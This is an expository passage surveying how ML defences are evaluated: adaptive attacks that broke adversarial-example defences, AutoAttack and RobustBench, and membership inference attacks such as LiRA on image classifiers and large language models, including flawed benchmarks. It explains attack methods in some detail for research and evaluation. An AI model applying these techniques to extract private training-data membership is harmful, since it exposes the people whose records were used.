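In 2017 almost no one tested a new defence with an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these newer defences were robust. They selected 13 from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially weakened all of them. They did this with existing attack techniques, so they blame the way the defences' inventors had applied those techniques.

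Some of their results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, are below.

| Defence | Robust accuracy before | After the outside attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
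| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

Verma and Swami's error-correcting defence trains many networks, each of which sorts the ten categories into two random groups and answers 0 or 1 to indicate the input's group. Every category therefore has its own string of zeros and ones. The defence chooses the category whose string is closest to the networks' answers, so an attacker should have to fool many networks at once.

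Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy on ten equal categories should be no more than 10%. They took the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy hadn't dropped far enough. The high accuracy came from a numerical error in their code, which included steps that amount to computing $\log(\exp(z))$. This equals $z$ on paper, but if $z$ is very negative, the computer rounds $\exp(z)$ to zero, and the logarithm of zero is not a usable number. Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps, attacked the networks' raw outputs and reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong categories in turn, with five restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

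Asymmetrical adversarial training failed for a subtler reason. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected it to survive, because its inventors, Yin and colleagues, seemed to have done everything right. In one version, a classifier labels the picture, and then a detector trained for that category can reject it. An attacker who wants a cat labelled "dog" has to make the classifier output "dog" and also make the dog detector accept the picture. Let $h_i$ be the score of the detector for category $i$, and $y$ the true category. The inventors' attack first fooled the classifier and then maximised

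$$\max_{i\ne y} h_i(x').$$

This raises the highest score among the wrong detectors. Suppose the classifier labels a picture "dog" but the deer detector has the highest score. The attack then works on the deer detector, which the defence does not use for that label, and the dog detector still rejects the picture. The attack could fail even if it maximised this score perfectly, so more steps would not have solved the problem. For each wrong category $t$, Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed the classifier towards $t$ and then maximised $h_t(x')$. With a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

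Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas behind the 13 defences may still have value. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the picture and then classifies it. When they removed the reconstruction step and attacked the network alone, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although it had no adversarial training. Training on reconstructed pictures may therefore add a little robustness. That gain did not carry over when ME-Net was combined with adversarial training. The combination reached 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%. Mixup inference averages the network's outputs over blends of the picture with other pictures. It kept 43.9% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the network without it, so at most about 1.4 percentage points of its reported gain were real.

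### How the inventors replied

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defences before publishing and offered them the adversarial examples. They report that the developers of 12 defences confirmed the results and those of the thirteenth did not reply. This is strong support for the measurements, though it comes from the attackers themselves.

The two papers record only a few specific comments from the inventors, and these concern what the inventors had intended. The inventors of the input transformations told Athalye and colleagues that one transformation, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, might be stronger against an attacker without complete information about the process, which is a different threat model from the one tested. One of the nine papers from 2018 proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, and its authors said they had not meant it as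 a defence.

### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for each defence takes expert time, and inventors often choose poor settings for standard attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, created AutoAttack to remove those choices. It consists of four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
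- **APGD with a logit-ratio loss** uses the same search but a different loss, and aims at nine wrong categories in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The attack succeeds if this change is within the budget.
- **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries and searches at random, without gradients.

An image counts as a failure of the model if any of the four attacks fools it.

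APGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better points. Starting with large steps lets it explore before it refines the result with smaller ones.

The loss can also make an attack fail. A defender can erase the gradient of cross-entropy by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which doesn't change any label. Croce and Hein's alternative is

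$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the true label and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If a cat picture has logits of 8 for cat, 6 for dog and 3 for deer, the loss is $-(8-6)/(8-3)=-0.4$. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $-200/500$, which is again −0.4. (AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that aims at a chosen wrong category.)

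Croce and Hein fixed AutoAttack's settings, such as the 75% threshold and 100 steps per run, for all models, so the inventor of a defense has nothing to tune.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For the remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 percentage points, and its developers had used 180 restarts in their own attack. The median drop from reported to measured accuracy was about 4 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Measured accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, for which they added averaging to the attack to account for the randomness.

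A drop of 4 points is much smaller than those in the re-attack studies, but it exceeds the gains of one or two points that many papers claim. The larger drops also changed the ranking. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two highest reported robust accuracies were 68.7% and 66.9%, and AutoAttack lowered them to 36.45% and 26.93%. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% and overtook both.

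Using several different attacks mattered a great deal. On one model, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss was 89 percentage points higher than under the best of the other attacks. APGD with the logit-ratio loss was the most reliable, and accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack.

### RobustBench

RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues run, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers run the attack themselves and do not rely on the inventors' figures. To keep the test reliable, they exclude three kinds of model:

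- models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs
- models with random parts
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture

Croce and colleagues say that the kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes often only make gradient-based attacks harder, and that no standard test works well across them. They acknowledge that these exclusions could bias the ranking. ME-Net, for instance, was ineligible because it is randomised. A high position on RobustBench therefore shows that a model does well among ordinary deterministic networks, most of them adversarially trained.

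The ranking has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that anyone has measured. AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. When it does, the organisers try their own adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same.

The leading CIFAR-10 results that Croce and colleagues published date from March 2021 or earlier. Their ranking has remained open to new entries, so these figures show only how it stood at that time.

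| Entry | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Extra data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (March 2021) | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% | yes |
| Gowal and colleagues (October 2020) | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% | yes |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation*, second model (March 2021) | 88.50% | 64.64% | 64.58% | synthetic images only |

The last two accuracy columns differ by at most 0.06 points. The lower figures are weak evidence about what a determined outsider could achieve, because they come from the inventors' own evaluations, which combined AutoAttack with one more attack.

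The ranking also omits undefended models, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy each defence loses. According to *VanillaBench*, this loss has shrunk in recent models but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Attacks with the same name but different code

A standard attack is only useful if the code works. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, many of them rewritten by people who had not invented them. AttackBench runs each implementation as follows:

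1. It puts a counter around the model and stops the attack once it has used its allowance of queries. Computing an output and computing a gradient each count as one query.
2. For each picture, it records the smallest change that fooled the model at any point in the run, even if the attack returned a worse one.
3. It uses these changes to plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget.
4. It takes the smallest change that any implementation found for each picture and plots the same curve for this combined "best attack".

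The score compares the areas under the two curves. Let $\rho$ be the model's clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, $A$ the area for the implementation being scored and $A^*$ the area for the best attack. The score, called *local optimality*, is

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds has $A=\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ and scores 0, while one that matches the best attack on every picture scores 1. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and $\varepsilon_0$ is 20, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0=18$. If the areas are 9 for the implementation and 6 for the best attack, the score is $9/12=0.75$. The *global optimality* is the average score over all models.

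In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the results for nine networks and two datasets. APGD, the search method in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. They attribute such differences to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper that names only "APGD" as its attack therefore leaves the reader unsure how strong the test was. The earlier study also found five programming errors in the attack code.

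The score covers many budgets, so it is not possible to tell from the 26% figure how far the ART version would overstate accuracy at 8/255. The score is also relative to the best attack found so far. If all 102 implementations missed the same adversarial examples, the best of them could still score close to 1.

### What the failure rates say about the field

Independent researchers at least partly defeated seven of nine defences in 2018, and they defeated 13 of 13 in 2020. The 13 were not a random sample of published defences. If they had been, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of all published defences fail, because $0.79^{13}\approx 0.05$. Tramèr and colleagues, who ran the 2020 study, looked for defences that each illustrated a different idea, and when they expected two to fail in the same way they took only one. They chose k-Winners-Take-All because it masks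 gradients on purpose, which earlier work had called a fundamental flaw.

Selection can also favour strong defences, and the researchers chose at least one other defence because they expected it to be strong. They report every defence they initially selected, so they did not leave out the ones that withstood their attacks. Readers can't assume that critiques of single defences are free of such omissions, because a researcher who fails to break a defence has little to publish.

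The 2018 study has less of this problem because it covered every eligible paper at the conference. The failure rate it found is good evidence about ICLR in 2018, but nine papers from one year are weak evidence about other years or about defences with proofs.

Of Croce and Hein's 49 models, 13 (27%) lost more than 10 points, a much lower rate. This is the broadest of the three samples, but it is also biased, because several inventors did not reply or could not supply a model or code. Many of the models were also variants of adversarial training, which had already survived outside attacks. AutoAttack may miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack would find, so the share overstated by more than 10 points may be higher than 27%. Together, the three studies show that serious overstatement was common at leading conferences, but they don't establish a rate for the field.

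### When a fixed test becomes a target

Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Researchers can end up with such a defence unintentionally if they choose among designs by their AutoAttack scores. Croce and colleagues note that researchers commonly test new attacks on the same two public defences, and that some attacks may already be overfitted to those models.

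One response is to vary the test by automatically searching for a good combination of attacks, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Because this method builds on the attacks in AutoAttack, it may not help against a defence that stops all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues think no automatic tool can replace a hand-designed attack. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on four of the defences that Tramèr's team attacked, and it only partly defeated two that the team broke completely. AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, compared with 0.16% under the team's attack, although the two groups may have used different networks. AutoAttack cannot directly test many of the team's other targets, such as the detectors.

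AutoAttack sometimes did better than attacks designed by hand. With averaging added, it lowered the accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training to 26.3%, below the 32% that Tramèr and colleagues reached by hand. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The lower figure is closer to the defence's true accuracy under attack, whichever attack produced it. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

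The most convincing positive evidence comes from defences that different people have attacked in different ways. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training in 2018, and AutoAttack lowered its reported accuracy by only 3 points, to 44%, in 2020. An undefended network has about 0% accuracy under the same attacks, so most of that 44% is very likely a real gain.

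## Attack-based tests of privacy defences

For most privacy defences without a mathematical guarantee, as for defences against adversarial examples, the evidence is that someone attacked the model and had little success. The attack is usually membership inference, and here too a weak attack or a poor baseline can make a defence look more effective than it is.

### How the likelihood ratio attack works

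The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record is a member if the model's loss on it is low, because training lowers the loss on members. Carlini and colleagues, who defined the membership game described earlier, tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier and got an average accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, the guesses were right only 48% of the time.

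The attack fails because images differ in difficulty. A clear photograph of a ship has a low loss whether or not the network trained on it. To learn anything from the loss, the attacker needs to know what it would have been otherwise. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues proposed, estimates this separately for each record $x$ with label $y$:

1. Train many *shadow models*, which imitate the target model, on random halves of the available data. About half of them will have $x$ in their training data.
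2. Run each shadow model on $x$ and note the probability $p$ that it gives to $y$. Convert this to $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the shadow models that trained on $x$, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$. Fit another to the values from the rest, with mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$.
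4. Compute the same value $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ for the target model, and take the ratio

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

The attacker guesses "member" if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold. If the two distributions are exactly right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate. LiRA only approximates the distributions, so a better attack may exist.

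Suppose an odd photograph has an average value of 6 in the shadow models that trained on it and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target model gives 5. The ratio is $e^{-1/2}/e^{-9/2}=e^4\approx 55$, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy photograph, the averages are 8 and 7.8, and the target model gives 8. The ratio is about 1.02, which is almost no evidence. The simple loss attack would rank these photographs in the opposite order, since the model is 99.97% confident about the easy one and 99.33% confident about the odd one.

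With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the loss attack identified none. An older attack by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about outliers, came second with 2.2%, although its average accuracy of 53.5% was the lowest of the attacks tested.

Training the shadow models takes a lot of compute. One version of LiRA reduces this by using only shadow models that did not train on $x$, so the attacker can train them before knowing which records to test. The attacker then checks whether the target model's value is unusually high for a non-member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version's true positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full version's.

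### How an average can hide one exposed person

An attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate is a better measure than its average accuracy, but evaluators still compute it over a whole dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) lists this as the first of three pitfalls, followed by using weak or non-adaptive attacks and comparing with badly tuned DP-SGD.

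They illustrate the averaging problem with an absurd defence called "name and shame". It picks one person in advance and outputs 1 if that person's record is in the training data, and 0 otherwise. It protects everyone else perfectly, because its output does not depend on their records.

Suppose an evaluator tests it on a set $D$ of $n$ records, half of them members. The attacker knows the truth about the named person but can only guess about the others, so the attacker calls the same share $r$ of members and non-members "member". If the named person is a member, the attacker gets one extra true positive among $n/2$ members:

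$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=\frac{1+r(n/2-1)}{n/2}-r=\frac{2(1-r)}{n}.$$

If the named person is not a member, the attacker avoids one possible false positive:

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=r-\frac{r(n/2-1)}{n/2}=\frac{2r}{n}.$$

Each case has a probability of one half, so the average difference is $\frac{1-r}{n}+\frac{r}{n}=\frac1n$. No attacker can do better than this, and therefore

$$\text{TPR}\le\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}.$$

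With 50,000 records and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is at most 0.102%. The named person has no privacy, yet the defence looks almost perfect and would look even better with more records.

Real networks also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They kept 64 as shadow models and attacked the rest with LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate over all images, which is the usual measure, was about 4%. When they calculated the rate separately for each image across all the attacked networks, it was 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

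### Canaries in place of thousands of models

Few researchers can train 20,000 networks for each defence. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes well over 1,000 guesses about non-members, and an evaluator who studies a single record gets only one guess from each network. Aerni and colleagues therefore use 500 *canaries*, records that an evaluator puts into the training data to measure how much the model leaks about them. They train 64 networks, each on a random half of the canaries and all 49,500 other images, and attack each network using the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 mistakes.

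The canaries have to be as exposed as the worst real record. The attack's true positive rate was 99.9% on the most exposed real image but 63% on the 500 most exposed together, because exposure falls quickly down the ranking. The rate was close to 99.9% on images with random wrong labels. A network can only learn a random label by memorising it, so it gives the wrong label a high probability if it trained on that image and a low one if it didn't.

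Canaries should also not resemble one another. A single picture of a boat on land is unusual, but a network trained on 500 of them learns that boats can be on land and no longer has to memorise each picture.

### Five defences attacked again

Aerni and colleagues re-implemented five defences and tuned any privacy settings the defences had, while keeping at least 88% clean accuracy. Four came from peer-reviewed papers that aimed to protect privacy. The fifth, self-supervised learning, is an ordinary training method that illustrates how an unusual design can defeat a standard attack.

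HAMP trains a network to be less confident, then replaces its confidence values with random ones in the same order. LiRA relies on the original values, so it performed poorly. Aerni and colleagues ran the network on 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image and recorded which ones it classified correctly. This attack uses only the predicted labels, which HAMP's randomisation does not change, and it nearly tripled the true positive rate over the whole dataset. The randomisation had kept LiRA from detecting some of the leakage, much as gradient masking keeps PGD from finding adversarial examples.

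**RelaxLoss** reverses training whenever the loss falls below a chosen level, so that the network doesn't fit its training data too closely. Nothing in its design obstructs LiRA, so Aerni and colleagues used the standard attack with mislabelled canaries.

**SELENA** trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network on their predictions. For each record, it uses only predictions from networks that did not train on that record. Its inventors proved that these predictions reveal nothing about a record if SELENA queries the networks only on that record. But SELENA also queries them on similar records. If one network trained on a mislabelled cat, it may give the same wrong label to a near-identical cat, and the final network learns the mistake from that second picture. The attack's true positive rate was 13.8% for mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% for those with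 a possible duplicate. The duplicate was present only half the time, which limited the attack to about 50%. With the duplicate always present, the rate was 99.7%, though Aerni and colleagues consider that set-up less realistic. CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates with different labels, although SELENA's inventors had thought such pairs unlikely.

**Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD)** trains one network on the private images and a second on synthetic images that the first has labelled. Some earlier papers argued that this was private because the synthetic images did not look like the originals. That explanation had been tested as little as the one for inversion defences that Torp and colleagues examined. Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier test of DFKD with membership inference. In their test, the LiRA attack identified 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries.

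**Self-supervised learning** trains most of the network without labels, by rewarding similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Aerni and colleagues tested two such methods, SimCLR and MoCo. They measured the similarity of these outputs directly, which requires access to the inside of the network. Wrong labels are useless as canaries here, so they used pictures from ImageNet as canaries instead.

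The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, including those for three DP-SGD baselines.

| Training method | Standard LiRA, whole dataset | Adapted attack, canaries | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
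| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

For RelaxLoss, LiRA's rate rises from 2.2% over the whole dataset to 74.1% on canaries. Only the records changed, so the rise is not evidence of leakage that LiRA had missed. The undefended network's rate also rises, from 13.4% to 100%. For MoCo, adapting the attack raised the rate from 2.0% to 23.6% over the whole dataset, and switching to canaries raised it further, to 65.0%.

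Comparisons within a column are fairer. Every defence leaks less on the canaries than the undefended network does, but most still expose a large share of them. DFKD has the lowest average leakage of the five defences but the second-highest leakage on canaries, so someone who chose a defence by average leakage, the usual score, could easily choose one of the worst for the most exposed people.

### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

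Papers that propose a new privacy defence often report much better accuracy than DP-SGD. In the evaluations that Aerni and colleagues examined, no DP-SGD baseline had more than 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of these baselines used the original 2016 algorithm, with enough noise for a moderate guarantee (an $\varepsilon$ of 8 or less). DP-SGD has improved a lot since 2016, so this is another case of the weak-baseline problem.

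Aerni and colleagues also argue that a defence with no privacy guarantee should be compared with DP-SGD tuned purely for accuracy and measured leakage, even if the tuned baseline has no meaningful guarantee either. For this baseline, they used less noise, trained on several altered copies of each image and averaged the network's parameters during training. This gave an $\varepsilon$ above 3,000 for the medium-accuracy network and above $10^8$ for the high-accuracy one. These guarantees are meaningless, since even an $\varepsilon$ of 8 puts no useful limit on an attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

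The tuned baseline nevertheless leaked only 2.7% of the canaries at about 88% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for HAMP, the best of the other defences. At about 91% accuracy, it leaked 9.5%. A likely reason is that $\varepsilon$ bounds the leakage for the worst possible data and an attacker who sees every training step, while LiRA used only the final network.

This advantage disappears at higher accuracy. At 91.8% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked 63.2% of the canaries, while SELENA leaked 52.7% at 92.9% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues suggest that accuracy this high may require a network to memorise rare examples, which no defence could then hide. Their evidence supports DP-SGD as the best of these methods only up to about 91% accuracy.

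The study covers a single dataset, CIFAR-10, because the experiments were expensive. Aerni and colleagues checked that mislabelled canaries match the most exposed real image only for an undefended network, and chose canaries for the defences by reasoning and experiment. They don't claim that their attacks or canaries are optimal. For DP-SGD, they took the worst result from three kinds of canary, but they knew of no adaptive attack better than LiRA for someone who sees only the final network. A better attack could therefore raise the 2.7%. With no meaningful guarantee behind it, this version of DP-SGD needs the same continued testing as any other empirical defence. (Audits that check a stated $\varepsilon$ come in the next section.)

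### Benchmarks that reveal the answer

Aerni and colleagues could randomly choose which images each network trained on, but outsiders who study a large language model usually can't control its training data. They often don't know what the data contains, and they rarely have unused documents from the same source. Many have therefore collected documents after training, treating those the model had probably seen as members and newer ones as non-members.

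The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. An attack can do well on it just by recognising old text.

One way to check for this is a *blind attack*, which tries to separate members from non-members without ever querying the model. It is an ablation of the membership test that removes the model. If the members and non-members come from the same distribution, a blind attack can do no better than chance. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried blind attacks on eight published benchmarks. They used three simple techniques:

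- Extract every date in a text and guess "member" if none is later than a cutoff.
- Train a classifier on which words appear in members and non-members, ignoring their order.
- Find words or short phrases that are much commoner in members, and guess "member" if a text contains any of them.

They trained the classifiers on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. In the table, AUC is the percentage chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 50% is no better than guessing. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

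| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv papers, all months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
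| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the clues were very small. On the benchmark with arXiv papers from all months, Das and colleagues looked only at the years in each paper's citations. The Gutenberg benchmark matched members and non-members by year of publication, but the website had changed how it formatted book prefaces, such as by replacing ".htm" with ".html" in a link. The non-members in LAION-MI were machine-translated foreign captions, so they lacked odd characters that appeared in some of the original captions. Its creators had selected captions that were hard to tell apart on average, but some members could still be identified as outliers.

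The blind attack's lead is less than one percentage point on three of the benchmarks, and its classifier has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books together in either the training or the test set, the blind AUC on BookMIA fell from 91.4% to 80.3%, below the best published attack. But a blind attack can expose a flawed benchmark without beating the published attacks, because any score clearly above chance shows that part of the published score may have nothing to do with the model. The published attacks may have detected some real leakage, but these benchmarks cannot measure how much.

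Two other papers from 2024 reached similar conclusions. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection with an official test set. Almost every AUC was below 0.6 (60% on the scale above). The attacks appeared to work better when the non-members came from later dates instead. *SoK* (2024), a survey by Meeus and colleagues, counted more than ten new attacks on language models within a few months. Most of the researchers had tested them on data collected afterwards, and every such dataset in the survey had a strong distribution shift. The survey recommends splitting the data at random, inserting random unique sequences into the training data, or fine-tuning on a random selection of records.

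### Why a test set can still be flawed

An official test set doesn't solve the problem if someone cleans it differently from the training data. Duan and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training set, to separate the two groups more clearly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that this can make members and non-members differ in how often they contain repeated text. If a rare document has two copies and both go into the training set, deduplication removes one. If both go into the test set, they both remain, because the evaluator compares the test set only with the training set. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier based only on word counts that reached an AUC of 0.86 on some test sets cleaned this way.

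Computer code from GitHub was the one exception to the near-random results of Duan and colleagues. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a blind attack had an AUC of 0.79 on GitHub text, compared with 0.81 for the loss attack and 0.85 for the paper's own method. On mathematics, the blind attack reached 0.67 and the loss attack 0.68. Most of the apparent leakage in these two areas could therefore come from the text itself. However, the true positive rates on GitHub were 0% for the blind attack and 37% for the loss attack, which points to some real leakage. The 0% may also reflect a weak blind attack, since one built to find distinctive phrases, like those of Das and colleagues, might have done better.

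Another control keeps the attack and the records but replaces the model with one trained on entirely different data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that work with tables, and counts as leakage only the accuracy above what the attack achieves on the replacement model. This isolates the effect of training better than a word-counting classifier does, because the attack is the same in both tests. But the replacement model must be similar to the original, or the attack may behave differently on it for reasons unrelated to the training data.

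Wang and colleagues avoid the shift by drawing both members and non-members from the training data. Developers shuffle this data before training, so the documents used early in training come from the same distribution as those used later. The evaluator takes a copy of the model saved partway through its first pass over the data, then treats the documents already used as members and the rest as non-members. For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used step 97,000. Blind attacks on this split had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

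Six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.013, so the experiment could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52. The method also requires public training data in a known order, which many developers do not release.

### Stronger attacks on clean data

Near-random results on a clean split could mean that the model leaks very little or that the attacks are weak. Most of these attacks don't train shadow models, because training a large language model many times costs too much. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA on smaller models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using shadow models trained on more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words). LiRA succeeded, so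 pre-trained language models do leak membership, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single document more directly. The Allen Institute for AI had published OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, along with its training data and the exact order of training. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of that training, but inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The documents in each pair were matched by source, length and difficulty. The institute's own model had trained on the same data without these insertions, so it serves as a control.

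Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that they inserted once. Being in the training data raised the probability of each token by about 2.2% on average. The table shows how well an attacker could use this, depending on the model available for comparison. Every row except the first uses the difference in average log-probability between that model and the target.

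| Comparison model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| None (best of the attacks tested) | 0.566 |
| The published model from before this training stage | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the same original data in a different order | 0.745 |
| The exact counterfactual | 0.767 |

The attacks without a comparison model left most of the detectable signal unused. In the first section's terms, they have a large attack shortfall, and tests that relied on them understated the leakage. The retrained model in the third row is probably better than a real attacker could produce, because it used exactly the right data.

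Even the exact counterfactual rarely identifies an individual document. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 3.8% of members, or 8.8% after adjusting for the uncertainty in each document's score. With a separate threshold for each source, the unadjusted score identified 52% of the posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

A collection of documents is much easier to detect than a single document. The average difference between the two documents in a pair was 0.0221 in log-probability per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so one pair is weak evidence. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard error to $0.0309/\sqrt{13}\approx0.0086$. The expected difference is then about 2.6 standard errors, which a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect about 80% of the time. This calculation assumes well-matched non-members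 and a very good comparison model.

The matching was essential because training on some arXiv papers also made other arXiv papers more likely. Those that Banaei and colleagues had held out of training became more likely by 0.0421 per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 that an arXiv paper gained from being in the training data itself. Without matched non-members, an attacker would mostly be detecting that the model had trained on similar papers.

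### Claims about defences and unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model, for example after a deletion request. Methods for this are called *machine unlearning*, and researchers often test them by running a membership inference attack on the deleted records. A flawed benchmark can make an unlearning method look better or worse than it is.

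Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.80 on the original model, 0.78 after unlearning, and 0.78 on a similar model that never trained on any of the records. The benchmark's date shift then explains the attack's remaining success, and the attack gives no sign that the records still influence the unlearned model. Without the third figure, the unlearning method would seem to have failed. A change to the model could also disturb the attack's response to old text and lower the AUC without removing any memorised records. Das and colleagues conclude that the existing attacks are unreliable for checking unlearning. They make the same criticism of a study that used benchmarks with these shifts to test whether watermarking a model's text hides its training data.

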